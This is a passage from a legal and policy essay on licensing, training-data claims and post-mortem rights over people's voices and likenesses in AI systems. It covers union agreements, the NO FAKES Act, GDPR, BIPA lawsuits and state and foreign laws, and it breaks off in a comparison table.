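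The system had gaps. By March 2026 users could also upload photographs of friends and relatives, and OpenAI relied on the user's word that those people had consented. Deleting a video from Sora could not remove copies already posted elsewhere. OpenAI had tightened its rules on celebrity deepfakes only after the actor Bryan Cranston and the performers' union SAG-AFTRA pressured it, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI tightens guardrails around celebrity deepfakes*.

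OpenAI's Sam Altman announced plans to let people make money from their cameos, according to the law review article *Forgiveness Before Permission*. The influencer and boxer Jake Paul had already opened his cameo to the public. Béchard thinks the free exposure made commercial sense for Paul, who could get attention first and royalties later.

On 24 March 2026, OpenAI announced that it was closing Sora. The app shut on 26 April. OpenAI said developers' access would end on 24 September and that it would eventually delete users' data (OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*). According to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026), the company wanted to concentrate its staff and scarce computing power on other products, so the closure is not evidence that the permissions failed. But users had these permissions only because OpenAI chose to offer them, and anyone who had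 hoped to earn royalties from a character lost the chance to do so on Sora.

### What the union agreements require

SAG-AFTRA represents about 160,000 American performers and other media workers. Its latest film and television agreement runs from 1 July 2026 to 30 June 2030, and 91.4% of voting members approved it, according to Screen Daily. The agreement distinguishes replicas made in connection with a performer's job on a production from "independently created" replicas, which the producer did not make. A scan from CAA's vault would probably count as independently created.

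Under the previous agreement, producers needed consent to use an independently created replica but could negotiate any fee. They must now pay at least the daily minimum for an actor, plus residuals (payments for reuse) wherever a live performance would have earned them. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) lists several other changes:

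- A replica built from ordinary footage, without a scan, gets the same protection as one built from a scan.
- A producer may not use a replica during a strike if the use needs the performer's consent and she could have refused to work.
- A producer who passes a replica to another company stays responsible for it, unless the union approves the new holder and the new holder accepts the same duties.
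- For productions that start filming from July 2027, a producer needs the actor's consent to use a replica to dub her performance into another language.

The rule on transfers would help a performer in Yin's position. The strike rule protects the union's main source of power, since a studio that could keep filming with replicas would have less reason to settle. The dubbing rule helps the actor on screen but not the foreign actor who would otherwise have dubbed her. If an American star lets a studio clone his voice in German, someone like Manfred Lehmann loses the job and has no say, because nobody has copied his voice.

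The video-game agreement, which members ratified in July 2025 after a strike of almost eleven months, runs until 31 October 2028. A studio that generates lines in an actor's voice owes the actor a session fee for every 300 lines, with a line counted as about ten words or a single sound such as a grunt (Slator's *Voice Actors to Vote on New Video Game Agreement Regarding AI Speech*). If the studio builds in a chatbot that generates new speech in the actor's voice during play, the minimum rises to 7.5 times the basic rate (GamesBeat's *SAG-AFTRA board approves agreement with game companies on AI and new contract*).

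Under SAG-AFTRA's video game agreement, a studio needs a performer's consent in a separate document or a rider that she signs specifically, and it must describe the use, including whether her character will use slurs. It generally can't ask for consent to future games when it first hires her, except for planned series. Within 90 days of release, it must report which characters used replicas and how it calculated her pay, according to FKKS's *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement*. Simon Lee had no such report. The game agreement is weaker than the film agreement in one respect, because it sets no minimum fee for most independently created replicas (Mondaq).

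For audio advertisements that change with the listener's location or the weather, the Joint Policy Committee (2025) lists a fee of $577.50 for a one-hour session, plus payment for use. The producer also needs the performer's written consent before creating a replica of their voice.

### The union exemption in the NO FAKES Act

The U.S. Senate text of the NO FAKES Act would exempt from its licensing rules any licence that "is governed by a collective bargaining agreement that addresses digital replicas". The exemption would remove the ten-year limit and the requirements for a signed document and a description of the intended uses. The ban on assignment during a person's lifetime would still apply because it is in a different part of the bill, so a union could not agree to let a studio own an actor's voice outright.

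There is a good case for this, because a union that knows the industry can write better rules than Congress and may want to trade a longer licence for payment by the line. The word "addresses" is the weak point, since the bill sets no minimum standard for the agreement's terms. SAG-AFTRA probably wouldn't accept a single sentence letting studios do as they like with replicas, but a weaker union might, and its members would then have less protection than people with no union.

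The exemption also covers the rules on children's licences, including the five-year limit and the requirement for court approval. The 2026 film agreement forbids producers from using a child's replica in nude or simulated sex scenes. That rule is important but much narrower than a judge's review of the contract.

### Whether ownership gives people bargaining power

Without any right over her voice, a narrator has nothing to license, because a publisher can clone it from an old audiobook for free. A property right would require the publisher to get her permission, but so would a personality right. Ownership may raise the price of voices that several companies want, since buyers pay more for exclusive control that they can enforce against rivals, as in *Haelan*.

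How much she can charge then depends on how easily the publisher can replace her. Suppose the publisher expects to earn $5,000 from an audiobook in her voice and $4,900 from the same book in the next-best voice on a marketplace, before paying for either voice. It will pay her at most $100 more than the other voice costs, however strong her legal right is. If she is famous enough that listeners buy the book to hear her, the difference in earnings might be most of the $5,000.

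The Chinese prices fit this explanation. The same Civil Code protects an extra and a professional actor, yet the actor may ask for a hundred times as much. Comparing similar performers under dignity-based and property-based laws would be a better test, but nobody seems to have done it. Still, the legal basis probably affects prices less than fame does.

| | Star | Working voice actor | Unknown person |
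|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deal | An individually negotiated licence or a share of revenue | Union fees or marketplace payouts | One small payment, or a fee per video |
| Public figures | Half the royalties on a song, in Grimes's offer | $577.50 for a union advertising session; about $2,100 in total for the average seller on ElevenLabs | About $15 per video in China; up to a few thousand euros from avatar companies |
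| The buyer's alternative | Often none | Another actor or an invented voice | The next face in the catalogue |
| Who checks the use | Agents and lawyers | The union, or the marketplace's own records | Usually nobody else |

Producers can also avoid human sellers. Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated "actress" who appeared in 2025, isn't supposed to be a copy of anyone, so no one can refuse permission for her. Observers had expected SAG-AFTRA to demand that producers pay into a fund whenever they used such a character. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections* reports that studios would not consider this "Tilly Tax". They agreed instead not to give a human role to a synthetic performer unless it brings "significant additional value", even compared with a replica of a real actor. The agreement doesn't define the phrase, but the union can take a producer to arbitration and seek more than an actor's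 ordinary fee. Actors could not have won this concession through a right over their own faces, whether based on dignity or property.

British actors are trying a similar approach with even less legal protection, because the United Kingdom has no general right over one's image or voice. In December 2025, members of the actors' union Equity voted overwhelmingly in a non-binding ballot to refuse digital scanning on set (Sky News' *SAG-AFTRA reaches tentative deal with studios, in bid to avoid strikes* (2026)). A producer can replace one actor who refuses a scan much more easily than a whole cast. Each narrator who licenses her voice cheaply lowers the price that the others can ask. Unions also deal with this problem, which individual rights can make worse.

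A legal right still matters for people outside these agreements, because a union can bind only the companies that sign with it. No union had negotiated Linnea Sage's job on Fiverr, for example. On the whole, though, property rights give bargaining power mainly to people who already have some.

### Earnings and lost work

ElevenLabs publishes the clearest figures on what cloned voices earn. By about May 2026, it had paid out more than $22 million, twice the total of six months earlier, and over 10,400 people were earning on its marketplace. That averages about $2,100 each since payments began, and at most about $175 a month over the latest six months.

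A few sellers earn far more. The voice actor Jessica Anne Bogart made more from the marketplace than from her previous five years of acting, and the audiobook producer Simon Patrick earns a full-time living from his cloned voice. ElevenLabs chose its success stories to attract more sellers. Some voices bring in up to $10,000 a month, according to Novyny.LIVE's *Some AI voice "donors" receive up to USD 10,000 per month*, a second-hand report. If so, a seller at the top of that range earns as much as 57 average sellers, and the typical seller must earn less than the average. Sixth Tone's *Chinese Users Find Little Money in ‘Selling’ Their Faces to AI* (2026) found that people who licensed their faces had made little, despite the platforms' promises of quick money.

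These figures leave out the work that performers lose. ElevenLabs advertises that authors can produce an audiobook for under $100, compared with the more than $3,000 Patrick had faced, and that game developers can cast characters "without booking a single studio session". An actor loses work with each cancelled session, and she may not be the one whose voice was cloned. But Patrick could not afford a narrator for his daughter's novels, so his use of a clone probably took nobody's job. Bogart also got live bookings from customers who had first used her clone.

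Good data on how often each of these things happens are hard to find. Hutiri and colleagues write that unlimited use of voice actors' voices directly affects their income, but they do not estimate the loss. Li and Li (2026) report in *AI opens new creative doors, raises new concerns across China’s screen industry* that many actors in China who had done well from short dramas now struggle to find work, and some have changed profession. AI can replace actors in that industry with or without copying them, so better likeness rights might not bring the jobs back.

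### Whether faces should be for sale

Some people object to the market itself, even if it pays well. Xing Tang, a young extra at the Hengdian studios in eastern China, told The World of Chinese (2026) that selling her AI likeness was tempting because she couldn't afford to turn down work. But she also wondered whether she could risk selling her face before audiences had seen it. An actor interviewed by MPR News (2025) about Sora wanted to give permission, but also wanted to do the acting. A licence fee replaces some of the income from acting, but the actor still loses the work.

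A philosophical objection to these markets is that pricing a face encourages people, including the person whose face it is, to treat it as merchandise. The people with the most reason to sell are also the least able to refuse a bad offer. Margaret Radin, who distinguished personal from fungible property, called a similar problem a double bind, because a ban on sales denies poor sellers income, while a free market lets others profit from their poverty.

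Defenders of licensing reply that a market exists whether or not the law allows licences. Copying would indeed continue under a ban, and performers would earn nothing from it. But producers pay for faces largely because the law requires permission, so the paid market depends on legal rules, and legislators can choose which deals to allow. The reply is a good argument against banning licences, but legislators could accept it and still limit their terms.

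A paid market also doesn't require anyone to fully own a face. China's catalogues operate under personality rights, and in September 2026 the country's highest court issued guidance that applies those rights to AI face-swaps and voice clones. A Beijing lawyer summarised the new standard as "identifiable equals infringement" (Chen, 2026, *China's top court sets rules for AI deepfakes*). That standard gives drama producers a strong reason to buy permission from people, even though those people cannot sell the underlying right.

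Personality rights alone do not prevent bad contracts. Yile Deng, a Beijing lawyer who handles such disputes, welcomes the legal marketplaces but warns that people effectively lose long-term control of their face once they list it. In The Next Web's *The AI that took their jobs is now renting their faces*, she says the terms are often too vague to show who will use the face or why. China's Civil Code partly addresses this by requiring courts to interpret disputed terms in a likeness licence in favour of the person portrayed. A similar rule might have helped Simon Lee if his contract was unclear about medical advertisements, but not if it plainly allowed them.

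## Training AI models on recordings and photographs of people

A licence for a replica covers the person whose voice or face it imitates. The underlying software is also trained on recordings or pictures of many other people, who usually have no contract with its developer.

Suppose a company downloads forty audiobooks read by one narrator and trains a general voice model on them, along with thousands of hours of other people's speech. It keeps the model on its servers, where customers could use it to imitate her, but none do for a year. Then a customer uploads a few seconds of her voice and publishes an advertisement in which she seems to recommend a diet pill. This example involves three acts: copying her recordings for training, keeping a model that can imitate her, and publishing an imitation. Courts have already decided cases that resemble the third. Whether she can object to the first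 two depends much more on whether her right is based on dignity or property.

### What a model keeps of one speaker

During training, the software predicts a stretch of recorded speech, measures its error, and slightly adjusts the model's *weights*, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output. It repeats this across the whole collection. The narrator's books adjust the same weights as everyone else's recordings, so no part of the finished model comes from her recordings alone. Her forty books may have slightly improved how the model handles a pause or a question, but nobody can identify which weights produce that improvement.

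A company can also create a file specific to her, either by storing the set of numbers that represents her voice or by giving the model extra training on her recordings alone (*fine-tuning*). The company can find and delete this file.

A general model can imitate a speaker's voice even if its developer never had recordings of her. A customer's sample of her voice supplies what is particular to it, and the model supplies the rest.

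Training on someone and being able to clone her are therefore largely separate matters. This causes trouble for nearly every legal claim about training.

### Publicity rights, the two bills and cloning tools

Publicity rights mostly cover what a company shows or sells to the public. New York's statute applies to using a voice for advertising or trade, and the Illinois Right of Publicity Act covers the public use or "holding out" of someone's identity. A company that trains a model in private has not clearly done either. Some claimants are testing whether training is covered. Jason Isbell and several other musicians accuse the AI music service Suno of extracting their identifying attributes as well as exploiting them, according to Law360's *Jason Isbell Says Suno Exploits Identities Like 'The Borg'*. Their claim about extraction will be easier to argue if Suno's songs sound like them than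 if their recordings only helped the model learn general features of music.

Personality rights can apply before a likeness is used or published. China's Civil Code forbids making, using or publishing someone's likeness without consent, and it extends the rules on likeness to voices. The ban on making a likeness fits a clone built from one person, as in the Beijing case, but it fits a general model poorly because training one does not produce anybody's recognisable voice.

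The Danish bill covers sharing imitations, so it would not stop the training. The NO FAKES Act would create liability for two activities, and training is not one of them. The first is making an unauthorised replica available to the public. The second is offering the public a product or service that fits any of three descriptions in the U.S. Senate text:

- its primary purpose is to produce replicas of "specifically identified" people without authorisation;
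- it has little other commercially significant use;
- the provider, or someone working with the provider, markets it for that purpose.

An app marketed as letting users sing in Adele's voice would probably qualify, as would a model that a hobbyist fine-tuned on one rapper and posted for download. A website that mainly distributed such models would also lose the protection that the bill gives other online services when they remove material after a complaint.

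The bill gives a safe harbour to a service that can clone any voice a customer uploads, because the service is not aimed at specifically identified people. Its provider would not be liable, directly or indirectly, for replicas that customers published with it. The narrator could sue the customer over the diet-pill advertisement but probably not the company that supplied the software.

There are good reasons to protect general tools, since the same software lets a patient keep her voice after surgery and a film-maker repair a line of dialogue, and its provider cannot inspect every use. But the safe harbour does not require providers to check whether the speaker consented, so a service with no such check could keep the same protection as a careful competitor. Congress could keep the safe harbour and make it conditional on a reasonable consent check, which would be a small burden on honest users.

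"Specifically identified" also needs a definition. Lovo used invented names to sell voices built from recordings of Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage. If the phrase means any particular person, the clause could cover that product. If it means someone the provider has named, the provider could avoid the clause by using a false name, although Lovo could still be liable for publishing the replicas.

The bill as introduced would leave pre-2025 state laws on cloning tools in place. One is Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024, which Kato describes as covering tools whose primary purpose is voice cloning. He notes that even this law imposes liability for unauthorised use and distribution, not for cloning itself.

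### Copyright in the recordings

Copyright applies to training on recordings, because a developer has to copy them. But the person recorded or photographed usually doesn't own the copyright. Audiobook contracts commonly give it to the publisher, record contracts give it to the label, and the copyright in a photograph normally belongs first to the photographer. European performers have separate rights in their recorded performances, but they often transfer these to the producer too.

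The owner can therefore sue over training when the speaker cannot, and can license the recordings for training without asking her. The Beijing court held that copyright did not let Yin's media company authorise a clone of her voice. A court could still reach a different result for a general model, because it does not reproduce one person's voice.

People who make and publish their own material are better placed to challenge its use in AI training. A federal judge has let YouTube creators continue a lawsuit accusing ByteDance of scraping millions of videos to train video-generating software, though passers-by who appear in those videos have no share in the claim. According to Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit*, the judge found it plausible that the company had bypassed some of YouTube's technical protections.

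American developers also argue that training is *fair use*, an exception to copyright that allows some unlicensed copying. In *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025), a federal judge accepted this argument for books, largely because the plaintiffs had not shown that Meta's model harmed the market for their work. An audiobook publisher may have better evidence of harm, since synthetic narration competes directly with its recordings.

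Copyright rarely helps the speaker with the later acts, because it allows a new recording to imitate an old one. It protects writers better. Butt (2026) concludes in *Generative AI and Copyright Infringement* that a user who pastes someone else's lyrics into a music generator runs a high risk of infringement. So a songwriter may have a copyright claim over an AI song even when the singer it imitates has none.

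### European data protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers almost anything a company does with personal data, including recordings of the narrator and photographs of recognisable people. She doesn't need to be famous, own the recording or prove that anyone has imitated her for the GDPR to apply. In a thesis on voice cloning, *The Unauthorised Commercial Use of Person's Voice in AI*, Messo (2026) similarly argues from human rights law that the right to private life can protect a voice as personal data and as part of someone's personality.

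How a company uses a picture or recording determines whether the GDPR's stricter rules for biometric data apply. Measurements that software extracts from a face to recognise the person are biometric data, but a photograph does not count merely because it shows a face. The Dutch regulator fined Clearview AI €30.5 million in 2024 over a face-recognition database built from scraped pictures. The stricter rules would probably not apply to a developer who trained an image generator on the same pictures without trying to identify anyone.

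Even for ordinary personal data, the developer needs one of the six legal grounds. Consent is impractical for someone who scrapes recordings of thousands of strangers, and the narrator's contract is with her publisher. Developers therefore tend to rely on *legitimate interests*, which lets a company use people's data without their consent if it has a good enough reason. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, explained how this works for AI. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) sets out three steps:

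1. The company must have a lawful, clearly stated and real interest, such as developing a conversational assistant.
2. It must need the data for that purpose, with no less intrusive way to achieve it.
3. The interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh the company's interest.

The narrator could argue at the second step that the company could have licensed recordings from willing speakers. The third step depends partly on what she could reasonably expect. Her audiobooks were public, which counts in the company's favour. But she published them for people to listen to, and she had no relationship with the company. If she recorded them in 2015, she could hardly have expected them to be used to train an AI model.

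Jameson, Kowalczuk-Pakula and colleagues write in *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models* that companies welcomed the European Data Protection Board's confirmation that legitimate interests can justify AI training, but had hoped for more practical solutions. In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Cologne applied the legitimate interests test and refused to stop Meta from training on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts, partly because users could object beforehand. That reasoning is less helpful to a company that scrapes audiobooks, because it may never tell the narrators, who then can't object in advance. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR to say expressly that legitimate interests can justify processing personal data to develop AI.

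When a company relies on this ground, people have a right to object for reasons relating to their own situation. The company must then stop using their data unless it has compelling grounds to continue. People can also demand erasure after a successful objection, or if the company used their data unlawfully. If the company cannot tell which recordings are the narrator's, it may refuse an erasure request until she supplies enough information to identify them, which might mean sending another recording of her voice.

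These rights apply to the finished model only if it still contains personal data. Hamburg's privacy regulator argued in July 2024 that large language models do not store personal data. The EDPB took a stricter view five months later, saying that a model is anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance that someone could extract or query from it the personal data of people whose data was used to train it. It gives a model fine-tuned to mimic one person's voice as an example of one that is not anonymous.

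The general model in the narrator's case is harder to classify. A customer can generate her voice with it by supplying a sample, but this doesn't prove that the weights contain anything about her, since a model trained only on other people could do the same. She would need better evidence, for example that the model produces her voice without a sample.

If the developer trained the model unlawfully and the model still contains her data, a regulator must consider case by case whether the unlawful training also makes later use of the model unlawful. Another company that uses the model is expected to have checked how the developer obtained the data. If the developer has truly made the model anonymous, the EDPB thinks the GDPR does not apply to the model's operation and the earlier violation should not affect it.

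A company could therefore break the law, remove the personal data and keep a valuable product. This is defensible if the law only protects information about the narrator, because none remains. It is harder to defend if she also deserves a share of what her work helped to build. She could in principle seek the profits through a property-based claim, even after the company had removed her voice from the model.

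Another limit of data protection law is that it applies only when personal data is actually used. Lee and Sun identify this as one way it differs from publicity and personality rights. If OpenAI made its Sky voice entirely from another actor's recordings, Scarlett Johansson could have demanded little under the GDPR, however similar the voice sounded to hers.

### Illinois and the voiceprint lawsuits

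The American law that applies most directly to training is Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) of 2008, which covers fingerprints, scans of face geometry and *voiceprints* (measurements of a voice that can identify the speaker). Before collecting any of these, a private company must tell the person in writing what it will collect, why and for how long, and obtain a written release. It must also publish a policy for destroying the data, and it may not sell or otherwise profit from it. People can sue without showing financial loss and can claim $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one.

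In May 2026, a group of Chicago broadcasters, podcasters and audiobook narrators filed nine proposed class actions under Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA). The defendants are Adobe, Amazon, Apple, ElevenLabs, Google, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Samsung (Meisel, 2026, *Tech giants sued over 'stealing' voices of well-known journalists, voice actors*). The claimants say the companies extracted voiceprints from public recordings without asking. In the Google case, they link this to products including Gemini Live and YouTube's automatic dubbing (Biometric Update, *Tech giants sued under BIPA over voiceprints used to train AI*).

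Loevy & Loevy's *Eleven Labs BIPA Complaint* (2026) emphasizes how ElevenLabs treats celebrities. The company's "Iconic Marketplace" requires approval from Michael Caine, Matthew McConaughey or Maya Angelou's estate before a customer can use their voices commercially. The claimants, who include Lindsey Dorcus, a narrator of more than 200 audiobooks, say nobody asked for their consent. The comparison shows that ElevenLabs can run a consent system. It does not show that training requires the same consent as the marketplace, because the marketplace sells the identifiable voices of famous people and the claimants object mainly to training.

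The parties dispute whether the companies ever had voiceprints. The claimants say their voiceprints are in the models' parameters (weights), not in a database that ElevenLabs could simply delete. This supports their demand that the company destroy or retrain the models, but it also lets the company argue that if nobody can separate Dorcus's voice from everyone else's, the model may contain no voiceprint of hers. The claimants may do better to focus on the training process. If the software calculated a set of numbers for each speaker during training, those numbers might be voiceprints even if the company later discarded them.

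Earlier voiceprint claims were simpler. Whole Foods, for example, paid $300,000 to settle with 330 warehouse workers who said it used voiceprints for their ordinary purpose, verifying identity. In June 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss an Illinois woman's claim that Meta collected voiceprints from Messenger users (MediaPost's *Judge Sides Against Meta In 'Voiceprint' Battle* (2026)). Whether Meta had obtained her recordings in a form that could identify her remained in dispute, according to Law360's *Meta Fails To Knock Out BIPA Voiceprint Privacy Claims*.

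Meta won a separate California voiceprint case in September because the user had authorised the use of his voice data (Kimery, 2026, *Meta defeats California voiceprint suit as judge finds data use authorized*). That defence works against a company's own users, but it is much weaker against people like Dorcus if, as they allege, the company took their recordings from other websites.

Where a company's conduct took place may matter as much as whether the data can identify someone. Two Illinois residents sued Microsoft and Amazon over a face dataset that included their photographs, and lost in 2022 because the companies' relevant conduct had not happened primarily in Illinois. The ElevenLabs claimants stress that they recorded in Illinois and that the company sells to customers there. Yelovets's *When a voice becomes data* lists three questions among those raised by the nine lawsuits: where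 the conduct occurred, whether the data could identify a speaker, and who collected or controlled it. The allegations remained unproven in October. Google and Meta had asked judges to dismiss the claims against them, according to MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026).

BIPA can also apply when a customer uses a finished model. A proposed class action accuses Elon Musk's AI company of collecting face biometrics from people who upload pictures for its chatbot Grok to edit (Law360's *SpaceXAI's Grok Sued For Breaking Ill. Law With Face Scans*). A plaintiff in such a case doesn't have to find herself in the model's weights, because the company processes her picture directly.

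A 2024 amendment reduced the possible awards by limiting each person to one recovery for each method of collection, and a federal appeals court applied that limit to older cases in 2026, according to Mondaq's *From timeclocks to AI notetakers*. The ElevenLabs claimants argue that they can still recover separately under five parts of the law. If 1,000 claimants won the higher award of $5,000, the company would owe $5 million if each could recover once and $25 million if each could recover under all five parts. ElevenLabs reportedly has more than $500 million in annual recurring revenue, so an order to retrain its models could hurt it more than either amount.

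The table shows how far each right covers the three acts.

| Right | Copying recordings to train | Holding a general model | Publishing an imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| American publicity rights | Doubtful; claims are pending | Generally no | Yes, usually if the use is commercial |
| NO FAKES Act | No | No, unless the company offers the public a tool aimed at specific people | Yes |
| Danish bill | No | No | Yes |
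| Copyright in the recording | Possibly, but the claim belongs to the copyright owner | Rarely | Not if the sounds are new |
| GDPR | Yes; the developer needs a legal ground | Only if the model still contains personal data | Usually |
| BIPA | Yes, if the developer extracts a voiceprint | Only if the model contains a voiceprint | Not the publication itself |

### Getting a voice out of a model

Suppose the narrator wins and a court orders the company to erase her voice. What it can do depends on what it holds.

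| What the company holds | Can it delete her part? | What happens to cloning |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of her recordings | Yes, if it can find them | The existing model works as before |
| A stored voice profile, or a model fine-tuned on her | Yes | That clone stops working, but anyone with a new sample can make another |
| The weights of a general model | Only by retraining without her, or approximately | A new sample will probably still produce a clone |

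Retraining a model from scratch without a claimant's recordings is the surest way to remove their influence, but it can be very expensive and would have to be repeated for the next successful claimant. A developer can reduce the cost by dividing the training data into parts, training a separate model on each, and combining their results. It then has to retrain only the model whose data included the recordings. The developer has to plan for this before anyone complains, and the combined system may perform worse than a single model.

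Approximate methods are cheaper. A developer can train the finished model to respond with a different voice whenever a customer supplies a sample of a narrator's voice. This would help her more than removing her old audiobooks, because it deals with the imitation directly. But the developer would need to keep a sample of her voice, or something like a voiceprint, to recognise it. The method would also block some people who merely sound like her. Given how often recognition software made false matches in Kato's experiment, a crude block could stop a patient from cloning their own voice.

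Under the EDPB opinion, regulators can order a company to delete an unlawfully trained model as well as the recordings, as *The EDPB Releases an Opinion on AI Model Development and Deployment* notes. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo-storage company that had used customers' pictures to develop face recognition, to delete both the photographs and the models. The Commission relied on the company's misleading statements to its customers, so the case does not give everyone in a training set a right to have the model deleted.

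A court would have good reason to hesitate before ordering the destruction of a general voice model over a few speakers' recordings. Destroying the model would harm customers who had done nothing wrong and do little to prevent future clones. If the developer had published the weights, other people would still have copies. Destruction makes more sense for a model fine-tuned on one person, or for a company that collected most of its data unlawfully. In other cases, regulators could protect people better by requiring developers to honour objections before training begins.

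Erasure from a general model still has some value because it respects the narrator's decision not to contribute to a product she dislikes. On the dignity account, this matters even if the product never imitates her. But erasure gives her little protection against the diet-pill advertisement.

### Paying people for training

A marketplace can pay a speaker according to how often customers use the clone of their voice, but nobody can count how often a general model uses what it gained from Dorcus's audiobooks. One could try to measure her contribution by retraining the model without her recordings and comparing the results, but with hundreds of thousands of speakers the difference would probably be close to zero. The same would be true of almost every other speaker, even though the model could not exist if all of their recordings were removed.

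Individual bargaining will produce very low prices because the developer can replace any one speaker. A shared fund would avoid this, but someone would have to decide how to divide it. Suppose a company with $500 million in revenue put 5% into a fund for 250,000 speakers whose recordings totalled a million hours. Equal shares would give each speaker $100 a year. Payment by the hour would give $25 to someone with a one-hour podcast and $50,000 to a narrator with 2,000 hours of audiobooks. Many European countries already have a similar system for private copying, in which collecting societies divide levies on devices or blank media among rights holders.

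Developers can argue that a general model learns to speak much as a drama student learns from listening to good actors, and that the student owes those actors nothing. The comparison is fair on identity, because neither the student nor the model needs to sound like any of the actors. Unlike the student, however, the developer copies every recording and can sell the result to all of the actors' employers. Loevy & Loevy put the cost of traditional narration at $250 to $400 per finished hour, while ElevenLabs charges $99 a month for a plan that can produce a whole audiobook in several hours.

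The best argument for payment is therefore about labour and competition, and doesn't depend on anyone recognising a voice. A property right in one's own voice fits this argument badly because the developer mostly gains general knowledge of speech. A levy or a union agreement would fit better, and could also pay speakers whose voices no customer would choose to clone.

Someone who does not want to be part of a model at any price needs a chance to refuse before training begins, so developers would have to say whose recordings they plan to use. The ElevenLabs claimants are asking the court to make the company identify its sources after training because, they say, it has never published them.

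## Rights over a person's voice and likeness after death

A living narrator can turn down a licence, regret one she signed, or object when a company trains a model on her audiobooks. After she dies, either someone else makes these decisions or nobody does. A developer can still clone her voice from her recordings as easily as before.

### Why death separates the two grounds

If a narrator's rights over her voice are property, they pass to her heirs with the rest of her estate. The heirs can license the voice, sell the rights or refuse to let anyone use it. Treating the rights as property doesn't imply any particular end date, so legislators pick a number of years, as they do for copyright.

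If the right protected a person's dignity, it is harder to say what is left of it after she dies, because she can't feel humiliated and nobody else held the right. Most legal systems at least partly accept that such rights end at death. Under English and American law, nobody can defame the dead. French courts hold that the right over one's image ends at death, though relatives can sue over an injury to themselves. The GDPR covers only living people but lets EU countries make their own rules for the dead, and Denmark applies data protection for ten years after a death.

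Philosophers disagree about whether dignity should lapse in this way. Epicurus argued that death is nothing to us because we no longer exist when it comes, and on that view no voice clone can harm a dead narrator. George Pitcher replied in 1984 that the victim is the person as she was when alive. On his view, someone who promises a dying friend to burn her diaries and then publishes them wrongs the friend who asked, even though she never finds out. Someone who uses a dead pacifist's likeness to advertise rifles likewise wrongs the person the pacifist was when alive.

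Kirkpatrick's theory of authority also applies fairly well to the dead, since he thinks a deepfake can wrong a person who never learns of it. But the theory requires the person's consent, so strictly applied, it would forbid every new replica of a dead person who had not agreed in advance, even one her whole family wanted. A property right avoids this problem by letting her heirs decide, though they might approve a replica she would have hated.

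Incentives are a weak argument for rights over a person's voice and likeness after death. Suppose a 35-year-old singer expects her heirs to earn a dollar from her voice in 80 years. At 5% interest, that dollar is worth about two cents to her now, too little to affect whether she records another album.

### Three American states

The California Supreme Court held in *Lugosi* (1979), over Chief Justice Bird's dissent, that the right died with the person. The legislature reversed this from 1985, and heirs now hold the right for 70 years after the death. The statute covers people whose identity had commercial value when they died or gained it because of their death, as a murder victim's might. It does not cover a retired nurse whose identity had no such value, even if a neighbour cloned her voice. Since 1 January 2025, the statute has also required consent for digital replicas of the people it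 covers in films and sound recordings, with a minimum award of $10,000 for violations.

New York recognised no right over a person's voice or likeness after death until 2021. Heirs now hold that right for 40 years, but only if the person lived in New York at death and died after the law took effect in May 2021. The law covers professional performers and other people whose identity has commercial value. An amendment signed in December 2025 strengthened the requirement to get the heirs' consent.

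The condition about residence can determine whether any right exists. After Marilyn Monroe died in 1962, her executors told the tax authorities that she had lived in New York, which saved her estate from California taxes. Decades later, the company that held her estate's rights claimed control of her image under California law. A federal appeals court ruled in 2012 that the executors' statements bound the company and that Monroe, as a New Yorker when she died, had left no right of publicity to anyone.

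Tennessee's law exists because of Elvis Presley, who died in Memphis in 1977. A federal court decided in 1980 that his publicity right had not survived him, and the state legislature created an inheritable one in 1984. The right lasts for ten years after death and then continues until the heirs go two years without using the person's identity commercially. Presley's heirs and their successors have easily kept up that use, so their right could last forever. The ELVIS Act extended the law to voices in 2024.

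### Germany, Denmark and China

German courts had to decide how far the law protects a person's dignity after death in a case about a novel. Klaus Mann's *Mephisto*, published in exile in 1936, follows an actor who rises under the Nazis by abandoning his principles. Readers recognised the character as Gustaf Gründgens, who had been married to Mann's sister. After Gründgens died in 1963, his adopted son sued to stop a West German edition and won. The publisher took the case to the Federal Constitutional Court, which rejected its complaint in 1971 after the judges split three to three.

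The court reasoned that the right to develop one's personality requires a living person and so ends at death. The state's duty to protect human dignity continues after death and protects the dead from degradation. This protection weakens as the memory of the person fades, so the court set no fixed term. Another publisher released *Mephisto* in West Germany in 1981, and it became a bestseller.

Before 1999, relatives in Germany could stop an insult to a dead person but could not collect money. Marlene Dietrich died in 1992, and the producer of a musical about her life then licensed her name and picture for products including a special edition of a Lancia car. Her daughter sued. In 1999 the German Federal Court of Justice held that the commercial part of a personality right passes to the heirs, who can claim damages if it is infringed. The heirs may use this right only in keeping with the dead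 person's express or presumed wishes.

In 2006, Germany's Federal Court of Justice limited heirs' commercial rights over a dead person's identity to ten years after the death, in a case brought by the heirs of the actor Klaus Kinski. It took the figure from the 1907 statute on pictures, which requires relatives' consent to publish a person's picture for ten years after the person dies. Heirs' protection against degrading uses can last longer.

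Rights based on dignity usually have short terms, but the Danish bill would protect people against imitations for 50 years after death, Karttunen reports in *The Danish approach to copyright and deepfakes*, a briefing for the European Parliament. She also notes that the Danish authorities do not claim to be creating a copyright for citizens, and seem instead to be supplementing unwritten rules on personality rights. If so, Denmark would give a personality right a longer term than New York gives its property-like right. The draft requires the consent of the person imitated, so after that person's death the heirs would presumably have to give it.

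China's Civil Code sets no fixed term for protection after death. Article 994 lets a dead person's spouse, children and parents sue over harm to the person's name, likeness, reputation, honour or privacy. Other close relatives may sue if none of these survive. In practice, the protection ends when there are no close relatives left to enforce it.

| Law | How long after death | Whom it covers | Must anyone keep using the identity? |
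|---|---|---|---|
| California | 70 years | People whose identity has commercial value | No |
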